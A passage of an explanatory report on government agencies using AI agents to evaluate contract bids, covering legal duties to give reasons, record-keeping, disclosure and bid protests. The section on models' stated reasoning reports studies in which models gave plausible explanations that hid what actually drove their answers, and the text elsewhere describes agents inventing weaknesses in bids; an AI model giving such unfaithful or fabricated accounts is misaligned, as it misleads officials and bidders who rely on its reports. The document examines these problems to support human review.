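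Section 15.308 did not govern either purchase. The Army used the simplified procedures for ordering from pre-negotiated federal price lists, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was awarding an order to one of several companies that already held a contract. Both agencies still lost, which suggests that an agency cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by choosing a faster procedure.

### More text with less judgment in it

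An agent could have filled the Army's thin worksheets with pages on each bid and a comparison table. Tillipman calls the problem this creates a "documentation paradox". Procurement law calls for detailed narratives, tables and ratings, and a tool can supply all of them. If officials treat this output as the judgment itself, the file gets longer but records less of what any person thought. The neat tables also hide that nobody decided which differences between the bids mattered. Tillipman fears that the agency will first work out its reasons in litigation, when it is too late under *Chenery*.

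Tillipman's four conditions for usable output address this problem. Readable reasons tied to the solicitation's criteria and the bid's content give an official more to weigh than a bare score of 82. Evaluators must also be able to question or reject the output, and she does not count "cosmetic editing" as either.

An agency can write most of this into its contract with the vendor. Tillipman doubts that many will, because agencies are buying AI on vendors' standard terms. She uses law professor Cary Coglianese's term "nested opacity" for contracts that conceal what the technology already makes hard to see. Even a perfect contract would not meet the last condition, which depends on evaluators having enough time and knowledge of the bids to disagree with the agent.

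### The case that algorithms can satisfy the law

Coglianese is more optimistic about the legal duty to give reasons. He and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies can use machine learning within existing American law. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, in which the government explains why. They argue that reasoned transparency requires much less than critics suppose. An agency can meet this requirement by stating what it designed the algorithm to achieve, showing through testing that the algorithm does so accurately, and showing that officials applied it properly. It does not have to trace how the algorithm's variables combined to produce a particular result. Courts also defer to agencies most readily on technical predictions.

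This argument is strong where events later show whether the algorithm was right. If a regulator uses a model to choose which haulage companies to inspect, it can count how often inspectors find dangerous trucks. When a company objects to an inspection, the regulator can give it a real reason, which is that the model predicts faults well and that the regulator gave the model the company's correct records.

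The argument is weaker for the help-desk award. An agency can test how often its agent misquotes a bid, so the argument could support relying on the agent for compliance checks. But no later event will show whether night cover was worth $1.5 million, because that depends on what the agency values and the losing companies never perform the work. Good test results would show at most that the agent usually agrees with past boards. Coglianese and Lehr were also writing mainly about systems that predict or classify, and before agents could draft the reasons.

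### Whether reasons must describe how the decision was made

Both sides accept *State Farm* but disagree about what an agency's reasons must explain. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can justify a result by justifying the system that produced it, without explaining how the system reached it. Tillipman wants the record to show which features of each bid led to its rating and why the official preferred one bid to another. On that view, reasons must describe how the agency actually decided, at least in outline.

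American law combines both views. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court discouraged courts from questioning officials about their mental processes, so agencies do not have to give a full account of the process. But *Chenery* requires an agency to defend the grounds on which it acted, so a good justification is not enough if it played no part in the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared contrived.

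Suppose the official picks Company B because the agent ranked it first, then asks the agent for a paragraph supporting the choice. The paragraph may be accurate and persuasive, but it does not give the official's actual reason, which was the ranking. Another official might start from the same ranking, read the three staffing plans, and conclude that night cover is worth the price. That official has a reason of their own, even though the agent suggested it. The two written decisions could be worded identically, and a reviewer might be able to tell them apart only if the agency kept the prompts and drafts.

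### Whether a model's stated reasoning can count

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an agency might want to file this text as its explanation. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* warns that this text does not necessarily relate to the final output and so probably cannot replace documented independent judgment.

Experiments support the warning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to pick the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned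 it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an agency would need evidence that its own agent does.

In a bid evaluation, an agent might rate Company B highly because its bid is long and polished, then explain the rating by citing night cover. An agency can test for this by deleting the night cover from a copy of the bid and running the agent several times on each version. If the rating stays the same, night cover probably did not produce it. The test gives better evidence of how the agent reached the rating than the agent's own explanation does, but it examines only one feature at a time.

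The agent's explanation can still be useful as a proposed justification. The strength of an argument that night cover saves staff from waiting until morning does not depend on who wrote it, and an official can check its facts and decide whether to accept it. The argument can serve as the official's reason only after the official has checked and accepted it.

### Duties to give reasons outside the United States

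European procurement law concentrates on justifying the result to the losing bidders. Under Article 55 of Directive 2014/24, the authority must give a losing bidder the reasons for its rejection within 15 days of a written request. If the bid was admissible, the authority must also name the winner and give the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid. A paragraph praising the winning bid would not meet this duty unless it gave that bid's advantages over the bid of the company that asked. The authority may withhold commercial secrets.

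Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires an authority to send an assessment summary to every company whose bid it assessed, whether or not the company asks for one. The authority must do this before it publishes its award notice. Regulations under the act require the summary to give the company's score on each criterion, an explanation that refers to relevant information in its bid, and corresponding information about the winner. In most competitions the authority must then wait at least eight working days before signing the contract. A worksheet like the Army's, which only repeated the definition of a rating, would plainly fail to meet these requirements. An agent could write these summaries quickly, but any finding it fabricated about a company's bid would go to that company, which is best placed to recognize the fabrication.

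American bidders usually get less on paper, since a debriefing need only summarize the rationale.

European data protection law entitles individuals to an account of the process itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

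The ruling covers automated decisions, which since the *SCHUFA* case can include a score that officials rely on heavily. A benefits office that relies on an agent in this way cannot simply pass on the agent's own explanation as the principles "actually applied", because that explanation may not match what produced the result. Rerunning the case with a different income or address, as in the night-cover test, would come closer to what the court described.

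In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court reviewed a government registrar's decision to cancel the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents later exposed as Russian spies. The court held that where the law requires reasons, the official's own reasons must justify the outcome through a coherent chain of analysis, even if someone else could justify it. Under a rule similar to the one in *Chenery*, a reviewing court may not replace a flawed basis with a better one.

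However, *Vavilov* does not require officials to explain their software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man objected that the visa officer who refused him a work permit had used Chinook, a government program for processing applications. The Federal Court held that the test was whether the decision was reasonable, even if AI had contributed to it. A Canadian applicant may therefore get a sound justification without learning what part the software played.

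### Rewriting a tradeoff paragraph

Suppose the agent drafts this paragraph for the help-desk award:

> Company B shows a thorough understanding of the requirement and offers a robust staffing approach. Company A proposed a lower price, but its approach is not detailed enough and carries more risk. Company C received a higher rating, but its additional benefits do not justify its higher price. Company B therefore offers the government the best value.

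The paragraph mentions all three companies, price and quality, and reaches a conclusion. It would also fit almost any purchase with three bidders. The official checks the bids and the old help desk's call logs, then writes:

> The solicitation makes the technical approach significantly more important than price. I compared the hours of cover and response times in all three bids. Company A, at $10 million, staffs the desk from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. (page 22). I searched the rest of its bid and found no offer of later hours. Company B, at $11.5 million, keeps two technicians on duty all night (page 14). Our logs record about 60 calls a week from night staff at three sites, mostly from people who cannot work until someone resets a password. Ending those delays is worth the extra $1.5 million. Company C, at $14 million, also covers the night and will start on urgent faults within 15 minutes (page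 31), compared with 30 for B (page 17). That advantage supports C's higher rating. But we had nine urgent faults last year, so C would have saved us little more than two hours. I do not consider that worth a further $2.5 million, even with price the less important factor. I select Company B.

The opening sentence ties the choice to the weights the agency announced. In *Eleit*, the Army had promised to weigh technical quality above price but then recorded only that both bids were adequate. Here the weighting also makes it harder to justify rejecting C, the top-rated bid, so the official explains that decision most fully.

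The official replaces "robust" and "lacks sufficient detail" with hours, response times and page numbers, so a reader can check each claim, as GAO did when it played the recording of SOSi's answer. The official also looks for the same two things in every bid. The agent's draft criticized A for a lack of detail, but the agent hadn't checked whether B gave more. The same mistake got the Defense Intelligence Agency into trouble over Amentum's training program.

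The call-log figures connect the facts to the choice, as *State Farm* requires. The official does not put a dollar value on a password reset, and Section 15.308 does not require one.

"I" appears because the decision has to be the official's own, but the word alone doesn't prove that it was. An agent could also have written the second paragraph and invented the call figures in it. The paragraph would be valid only if what it reports is in the pages and the official made the comparison.

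The sentence about searching A's bid is the most likely to change the result. If A offered night cover on a page the agent missed, an official who searched the bid would find it. The agency would then lose its reason for paying B an extra $1.5 million, and would have to compare the bids again before awarding the contract.

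## Keeping records and disclosing the agent's part

In the rewritten help-desk decision, the official reports searching the rest of Company A's bid and finding no offer of later hours. A reviewer can check the page numbers against the bids, but only a record made during the evaluation can show that somebody did that search and that an agent did not simply write the sentence. The agency has to arrange for this record before the evaluation starts, because it cannot recover output that a tool has already deleted.

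### What an agency has to keep

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions. It defines a federal record as recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its actions or for the information it contains. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo of August 21, 2026, explains how this definition applies to AI.

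Under the memo, whether AI material is a federal record depends mostly on what officials do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it to colleagues or putting it into an agency system. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record. An employee who asks a chatbot early questions for a white paper, changes topic and never uses the answers has probably created no record. Outputs that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official business are probably records.

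The whole board works from the agent's draft findings on the help-desk bids, so those findings are records. An evaluator's private question about what a ticketing system does is probably not a record. The instructions that produced the draft are a harder case if only the evaluator who typed them saw them. But under the memo, records also include material that the agency must retain for its legal needs, and an agency that may have to prove it treated three companies alike will need those instructions.

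Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not federal records. However, the National Archives memo excludes only the commercial software itself, and the output is still subject to the ordinary test for federal records. An official who relied on the news report might therefore delete text that the law requires the agency to keep.

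One weakness of the memo is that several of its examples depend on whether someone saved the material in an agency system. It does not necessarily treat text that stays on a vendor's platform as "received" by the agency, so an evaluator could read the agent's findings on the vendor's website, retype the conclusions and argue that no record ever existed. The agency should save the findings anyway, because officials would still have relied on them.

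Agencies may destroy records only under an approved schedule, and some schedules set short retention periods. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, which officials use to create a later record, once the later one exists. The schedule for these records excludes anything needed as evidence of decision-making, including an agent's draft finding that helped eliminate a company. An agency that classed such a draft as intermediary and deleted it when the board signed its report would be misapplying the schedule.

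Agencies must keep contract files much longer. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.805 Storage, handling, and contract files* (2026) requires them to keep contracts and related records, including losing proposals, for six years after final payment. If a protest or lawsuit is still pending at the end of that period, they must keep the records until it ends. The Department of Energy's *DOE 1.1 Records Disposition Schedule* (2020) sets the period at 20 years after final payment. Under the six-year rule, most agencies would have to keep the file for a five-year help-desk contract for at least 11 years after the award.

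The National Archives memo also expressly leaves out e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits. A prompt that is not a federal record can still be evidence, and an agency that expects litigation has to preserve it.

### Whether prompts and discarded drafts are protected

Officials who accept that they must keep prompts may still want to withhold them. In American law, the deliberative process privilege protects the advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. Agencies have begun to claim this privilege for their exchanges with AI.

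In 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI to help decide which regulations to change or repeal. Its reasons for withholding some of them included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input", according to WIRED. Harper, in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, objects that the department had no apparent precedent for this, and that the same argument could hide nearly any policy officials developed with AI. John Davisson, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told WIRED that the privilege protects candor between people and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard, replied that working through a problem often takes several prompts, and that much of that process is deliberative.

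Davisson's argument works better for outputs than for prompts. If an evaluator asks the agent whether Company A's low price should worry the board, the question may reveal what the evaluator was thinking. The agent's answer contains no official's frank opinion, and neither do standing instructions that apply to every bid. An agency could release the answer and the instructions and black out the evaluator's question.

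State authorities disagree about how public records laws apply to chat logs. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld Louisville's refusal to release ChatGPT histories from the mayor's office. The decision treated prompts as notes and outputs as preliminary drafts, because city policy requires a person to review everything the tool produces. In February 2026, Pennsylvania's open-records office largely accepted similar arguments from the governor's office, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). By contrast, the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* considers both prompts and outputs subject to North Carolina's public records act.

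Under Kentucky's reasoning, a policy that requires human review makes the logs exempt, even though they may be the best evidence of whether anyone did the review.

Federal courts reviewing an agency's decision have been more willing to order disclosure. In a lawsuit over canceled federal research grants, Young (2025) granted the plaintiffs' request to complete the record on "AI Use" in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*. Young gave no reasons on that point, so the order is weak authority.

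A case about more than 1,400 canceled humanities grants produced fuller rulings. A former official testified that he had used ChatGPT to sort grants, and the Miami Herald reports that the chatbot's results went into a spreadsheet with staff recommendations. In December 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon found the government's record incomplete, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The record included only 23 documents from the agency and omitted a shared spreadsheet that had been the main tool of the review.

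The government then withheld 96 other documents, mostly by claiming attorney-client privilege. McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered it to produce all of them. The government had claimed the deliberative process privilege for 16 of the documents. McMahon held that this privilege does not apply where a lawsuit depends on the agency's reasons and intent, and that some of the 16 concerned only clerical work after the decision.

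That ruling does not mention prompts, and it gives a losing bidder only limited help. The government's motives were central because the grant recipients accused it of viewpoint discrimination, whereas bidders usually argue that an evaluation was unreasonable, whatever its motive. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record unless there is evidence of bad faith. The government made the same argument in a recent case over federal layoffs, which FindLaw reproduces.

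In a bid protest, GAO's rules call for the agency to produce its relevant evaluation documents. GAO does not require an agency to keep every evaluator's notes, but an agency that discards them risks being left with documents that do not support the award. It is therefore safer to keep prompts and drafts, even if they may be privileged, because the agency can ask a court to protect them but cannot produce them once they are deleted.

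### A minimum log for one evaluation

The log should let someone who was not there follow a finding from the bid to the award decision. For the help-desk purchase, it would need at least the following.

| Item | What the agency saves | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, its settings and the dates of each run | Whether all three bids went through the same system |
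| Instructions | Standing instructions and every prompt, word for word | Whether the agent applied the solicitation's criteria and no others |
| Documents supplied | The files as the agent received them, and a list of those it opened | Whether a chart or page went missing |
| Outputs | Every draft finding, rating and summary, including rejected ones | Where an error began |
| Human edits | Each change, with the earlier wording | What the evaluators added or corrected |
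| Acceptance | Who accepted or rejected each finding, when, and which pages they read | Whether a person exercised judgment |

An entry for the finding about Company A's hours might read:

> The agent drafted Finding A-14 on June 3 at 10:12 as "Staffing approach lacks sufficient detail." On June 4, from 14:05 to 14:40, Evaluator 2 read pages 20 to 41 and every staffing chart, and searched the rest for "night", "overnight" and "24". The desk closes at 8 p.m. (page 22), and no later hours are offered. Evaluator 2 rejected the draft wording, replaced it with "No cover between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m.", and accepted the reworded finding.

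This entry supports the official's statement that someone searched the bid, which the finished decision alone could not do. The times are useful too, because nobody could plausibly claim that an evaluator who accepted all 120 findings within four minutes had opened the bids. But an evaluator could also leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, so the log is evidence of review rather than proof.

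Other guidance covers parts of this list. The U.S. Army (2025) requires the owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate, including prompts and generated content. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, an opinion piece, proposes keeping full session logs. These logs show what the agent produced, but an agency also needs the records in the last two rows of the table, which show what people did with that output. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* lets agencies choose what to keep according to risk. Under that approach, a tool that copies prices into a table would need a much shorter log than one that drafts descriptions of a bid's weaknesses.

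Keeping these records takes little storage or staff time. Three bids of 300 pages each, at about 3,000 characters a page, come to roughly 2.7 megabytes of text. Even if the agent reread everything a hundred times and the log stored each reading, the total would be under 300 megabytes. Recording who accepted each of the 120 findings would take 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, and noting the pages would take somewhat longer.

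Running the agent again after a complaint would not replace the log. The Department of the Interior (2026) warns its staff that output can vary from run to run. Even with a repeatable agent, the agency would have to use the same model, instructions and files, and it would know what those were only from a log.

The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer API that July. Some large procurements take longer than that to go from bids to an award. An agency can't count on a vendor to keep a model running for the 11 years that the help-desk file must be kept.

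### A tool whose reports are "not saved"

The Special Operations Command solicitation that reserved the right to use AI on proposals described the tool as "an output-only system" and stated that "Any generated report data is not saved." Burr & Forman asks how a losing company could test the tool's initial review of its bid without that data.

The wording could mean that the tool stores nothing itself but evaluators copy its reports into the contract file, or that the reports disappear once someone has read them. The first would be harmless, and the solicitation should have made clear which was intended.

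The command probably had respectable reasons for deleting the reports. Bids contain prices and trade secrets that officials may not disclose before the award, and any stored copy could leak, which is a greater worry for a command that runs secret missions. The vendor may also have designed the tool to delete its output. Jones Walker, a law firm, points out that privacy rules may favor deletion while litigation requires preservation, and that vendor terms may leave an organization unable to retrieve its own prompts and outputs. A less respectable reason would be to prevent protesters from searching the reports.

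Deleting the agent's records does the least harm when the board's report repeats a fabricated weakness, since anyone with the bid can still see that it contains no such passage. Deletion does more harm when the agent leaves something out. If its summary omitted Company A's night cover and the board therefore never looked for it, only the summary would explain the mistake. Without the prompts, nobody can check whether the agent received the same instructions for all three bids.

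The agency also loses evidence. In its lawsuit over the Army's White Sands contract, TRAX alleges that the records do not show whether a person or an AI tool assigned the winner's strengths, according to Washington Technology. If the evaluators wrote those strengths themselves, a log like the one above would have let the Army prove it.

The duty to keep records until a protest ends would not preserve the reports if the tool deleted them weeks before the company learned it had lost. According to National Law Review, future protests will probably include disputes over agencies that failed to preserve prompts and AI-generated summaries. A British department would at least have to write down why it was disposing of the material, under a code of practice described in the government's guide *Using AI to manage the digital heap*.

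The agency can preserve confidentiality without losing the records. It can save its own copy in the contract file, where the bids are already kept under the same protection, and have the vendor delete everything it holds.

### What Washington State's chat logs revealed

To see what logs can reveal, journalists at KNKX and Cascade PBS requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. They received thousands of pages, including the Bellingham prompts about excluding a vendor. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) concentrated on Bellingham and Everett because those cities responded fastest and most fully. Seattle was releasing its logs in installments.

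Most of the logs contained mundane requests, such as fixing code or softening an email, but some showed how much of an official document came from ChatGPT. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter that ChatGPT had written in full from a three-sentence prompt. In a Bellingham letter supporting a grant application, about half the sentences matched ChatGPT's text fully or in part. None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance called for labels. Everett's IT department had also told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for policy decisions.

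The logs also contained evidence in the officials' favor. ChatGPT's output for one Everett employee described 29 public comments on a city plan as showing significant concern about rapid development. The employee had read the comments, thought they supported more housing, and asked whether the analysis was correct. Another employee criticized ChatGPT for citing a document that did not exist. These exchanges are good evidence that a person was checking the output, which the finished documents would not have shown.

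The requests returned no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so her chats were not saved. Lund described the work as "transitory" and now makes sure to log in. Her description may well be right, since JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* compares prompts on their own to browser history, which Washington's local governments do not have to keep. But when chats are not saved, only the person who used the tool can judge whether they mattered. The University of Washington has a better rule for its staff, which treats prompts and outputs as drafts but tells employees to export and keep any they will rely on for a substantive record.

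### Telling bidders and the public

A company can ask for records only if it suspects that an agent was involved. The most direct way to tell it is a notice in the solicitation, and the Defense Department has included one in several recent purchases. The Special Operations Command's notice was useful because it named the tasks the tool might do. But it said only that the government "may" use AI, so a losing company still would not know whether it had. For the help desk, a fuller notice could read:

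> The agency will use an AI tool to extract promises from each proposal and draft findings on how well it meets the criteria in this solicitation. Evaluators will rate each proposal before they see the draft findings and will check every finding against the proposal. The agency will keep the tool's instructions and outputs in the contract file. The tool's vendor may not keep proposals or use them to train AI models.

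Each sentence commits the agency to something a company can later ask about. An agency should not make these commitments unless it intends to keep them, because bidders may protest if it departs from its own solicitation.

Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists each tool's name, purpose, status and techniques. Company A can learn from an inventory like this that an agency owns a bid-reading tool, but not whether the tool read its bid. The Defense Department, the largest federal buyer, does not have to publish an inventory.

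David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, found that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation as high-impact AI. He told reporters that the others have either not adopted the minimum safeguards or not publicly disclosed them. Some may also not use AI for this work, or not believe the category covers it. The inventories do not show which explanation applies. Timm adds that underreporting makes it harder for companies to prove misuse. Agencies also have an incentive not to report, because disclosing a tool gives protesters evidence they would not otherwise get.

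Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers who owns the tool, how it fits into the decision, how people oversee it, what data it uses and what could go wrong. A supplier could compare that account of human oversight with what happened to its own bid. Departments were slow to comply after the standard became mandatory in February 2024. The records also describe tools only in general, so a losing bidder would still need to ask about its own case.

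### Questions to ask at a debriefing

Both Burr & Forman and National Law Review advise losing companies to use the debriefing for this. If the solicitation promised that government staff would make every final judgment, a question about how they did so concerns the agency's own procedures, so the agency owes a reasonable answer. Without such a notice, the agency may refuse to discuss its tools. Company A could ask:

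- Which page of our bid supports the weakness in our staffing plan, and who checked it?
- Did any AI system summarize, compare or rate the bids, or draft findings about them?
- Did the evaluators read our full proposal, and did they rate it before or after seeing the system's output?
- Did every bid go through the same version of the system with the same instructions?
- Has the agency kept the prompts, outputs and edits, and will it keep them until the time for protests has passed?

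The first question is the most valuable because it works even if the agency denies using AI or does not know that an evaluator used it. If an official cannot name a page, the finding is defective, whoever wrote it. Asking the last question puts the agency on notice that litigation is likely, which makes any later deletion of records much harder to excuse.

### How much to disclose, and when

One objection to disclosure is that companies will tailor their bids to the software. National Law Review already advises contractors to assume that a tool will summarize their bids, and to use clear organization and precise terms. Following this advice does no harm, because clearer bids also help human evaluators. But a company that knows the exact model and prompts could keep testing drafts on them until its score rose, without changing what it offers.

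The agency can reduce this risk by disclosing in stages. Before bids arrive, it can announce which steps the agent will perform and what people will check. It can withhold the model's version and the prompts until after the award. Some companies will guess the model anyway, particularly those that already work for the agency, so secrecy gives only partial protection and may favor those companies.

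Agencies should also review prompts that would help a bidder who saw them. If the instructions tell the agent to reward overnight staffing and the solicitation never mentions hours of cover, the agency should have disclosed that criterion to all bidders. Secrecy is easier to justify for technical details, such as how the agent divides a long bid into sections.

After the award, the stronger concern is protecting the other bidders, whose prices and methods appear throughout the agent's comparisons. An agency should not give that material to Company A at a debriefing. In a protest, GAO or the court can issue a protective order that lets a company's outside lawyers read the logs but not share them with the company. The same arrangement could cover prompts the agency expects to reuse.

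## Challenging an award in which an agent was used

Company A has only days after its debriefing ends to decide whether to protest. It has probably not seen the agent's logs and may not know that the agency used an agent. But it knows its own bid, so if an official says the bid offered no night cover, the company can point to the page where it did.

### Where to protest, and by when

The three forums for a protest have different deadlines and powers. GAO is independent of the agencies because it audits federal spending for Congress.

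| | The agency | GAO | Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The contracting officer or a more senior official | GAO's lawyers | A judge |
| Deadline after an award | 10 days after the company learns of the problem | The same, or 10 days after a required debriefing | No fixed number of days, but delay can count against the company |
| Effect on the contract | The agency normally suspends work if the company protests promptly | Work stops automatically if the agency hears of the protest in time | Work continues unless the judge orders a halt or the agency agrees to one |
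| Possible relief | The agency corrects its own error | A recommendation to the agency | A binding order |

A protest to the agency is the cheapest option and suits an error that anyone can confirm by opening the bid, such as an overlooked page. But while Company A waits for the agency's answer, it may lose the chance to stop the contract through a GAO protest.

Suppose the agency announces the help-desk award on day 0 and debriefs Company A on day 8. GAO will accept a protest until day 18. But work stops automatically only if the agency receives GAO's notice of the protest by day 13, five days after the debriefing. GAO may take a day to send the notice, so the company should file by day 12. Even then, the agency can let work continue if it finds that urgent circumstances or the government's best interests require it.

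GAO (2025) described to Congress a dispute over military satellite terminals in which ATP Gov missed the five-day limit. The Air Force had required terminals to be certified by the time bidders submitted proposals, but it chose one that was not. GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the proposals or rewrite the solicitation. The winner was already performing the contract, and the Air Force refused, citing cost, delay and national security. GAO concluded that ATP had no effective relief and asked Congress to pass a special bill repaying ATP's proposal costs.

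Companies bidding for larger defense contracts may send written questions after the debriefing, and the five days start only when the Defense Department has answered them. A company can therefore ask whether an agent drafted the findings without losing its chance to stop the contract. Defense contracts made up 50.5% of protests in fiscal year 2018, when these debriefings began, and 44.2% in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). This drop suggests that companies protest less when they get better explanations, though other changes may also have contributed.

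A company that wants to challenge a problem apparent from a solicitation's text must meet the earlier deadline, which falls when bids are due. The Court of Federal Claims follows the same rule under *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007). A company that objected to the Special Operations Command's plan to use an AI tool without saving the tool's reports probably had to protest by then. If it waited until it lost, it could still argue that a particular finding was false, but would struggle to argue that the command should not have used the tool at all.

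### What reviewers examine and what they can order

GAO reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable, followed the solicitation's criteria and complied with procurement law, but it does not score the bids again. The Court of Federal Claims similarly asks whether the decision was arbitrary. Company A will therefore lose if it argues only that its staffing plan deserved a better rating. It has a much better case if it can show that the agency relied on a passage that is not in the bid.

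In a GAO protest, the agency normally has 30 days to produce a report containing the contracting officer's account, its legal arguments and the relevant evaluation documents. For many companies, this report will be the first evidence that the agency used an agent. The company then has ten days to respond. If it finds new grounds in the agent's log or another document, it must raise those within ten days too.

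Evaluators rarely have to answer questions in person. GAO held hearings in only three cases in fiscal year 2025. GAO must decide a protest within 100 days, and it reported meeting that limit in every case in fiscal year 2026, after extending deadlines for 249 cases interrupted by a 43-day government shutdown.

If GAO sustains a protest, it can recommend that the agency reevaluate the bids, change the solicitation, end the contract or pay the company's legal costs. Agencies nearly always comply, and no agency failed to comply fully in fiscal 2026. The court can order an agency to reconsider, and can award a company the cost of preparing its bid. Neither GAO nor the court can award the profit the company would have made.

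Protesters seldom win when GAO decides a protest on its merits. In fiscal 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases, 6% fewer than the year before. It decided 380 protests on their merits and sustained 53, or 14%. In three of the previous four years the rate was between 13% and 16%, and in 2023 it was 31%. The most common reasons for sustaining a protest in 2025 were an unreasonable technical evaluation, an unreasonable evaluation of cost or price, and an unreasonable rejection of a proposal. An agent could cause an unreasonable technical evaluation by inventing a weakness, or an unreasonable rejection by wrongly reporting that a form is missing.

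Companies that protest an award often get some relief without a ruling in their favor. GAO's "effectiveness rate", which SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* explains as covering both sustained protests and corrective action by agencies, was 52%. GAO sustained only 53 protests, about 3% of the 1,737 cases it closed, so most of this relief came from agencies that chose to fix a problem instead of defending the award.

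Agencies do not have to report why they take corrective action after a protest. If a contracting officer checked Company A's bid after a protest, realized that the agent had made up a weakness, and reopened the competition, GAO would dismiss the protest without publishing anything about the agent. The lack of a sustained protest over AI is therefore weak evidence that agents have caused few errors.

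### Salient CRGT's abandoned allegation

The first known allegation of this kind at GAO came from Salient CRGT, a Virginia technology company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had chosen a competitor, Omni Fed, for an order covering cloud services and software development. According to Burr & Forman, Salient claimed that the agency had "improperly relied upon artificial intelligence (AI), rather than agency evaluators". Salient also challenged the evaluation of both companies' bids and the tradeoff between them. GAO denied the protest on January 5 in *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026).

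GAO dismissed the AI allegation as abandoned. GAO usually considers an argument abandoned if the agency answers it in its report and the company does not return to it in its response. Burr & Forman infers that Salient dropped the argument because it lacked the information to support it.

GAO has no reason to decide an argument that a company has abandoned, so the case covered in Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* does not establish whether the agency used AI, or whether using it in place of evaluators would have been unlawful. The article says only that GAO dismissed the allegation, which readers could take to mean that GAO had investigated it and found it false.

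### The White Sands contract

The fullest public record so far comes from a contract for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range, a weapons testing site in New Mexico. The Army received three bids, including one from TRAX International and one from Southwest Range Services, which was already doing the work. The solicitation made technical quality significantly more important than past performance, and all the non-price factors combined significantly more important than price. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results.

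| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |

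The source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth about $29.4 million more, a premium of 7% over TRAX's price.

The Army assigned TRAX's bid a single weakness, for planning to reorganize the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX replied that its bid referred to "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness "errantly" but called this a "harmless error". Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* attributes "harmless error" to GAO, which was quoting the Army.

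GAO denied the protest on May 14, 2026. It agreed with the Army that the mistake had caused no competitive prejudice, because TRAX had not shown that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the bids but never mentioned it when explaining why Southwest Range's bid was better. The weakness also concerned continuity of operations, which the solicitation made significantly less important than management and staffing.

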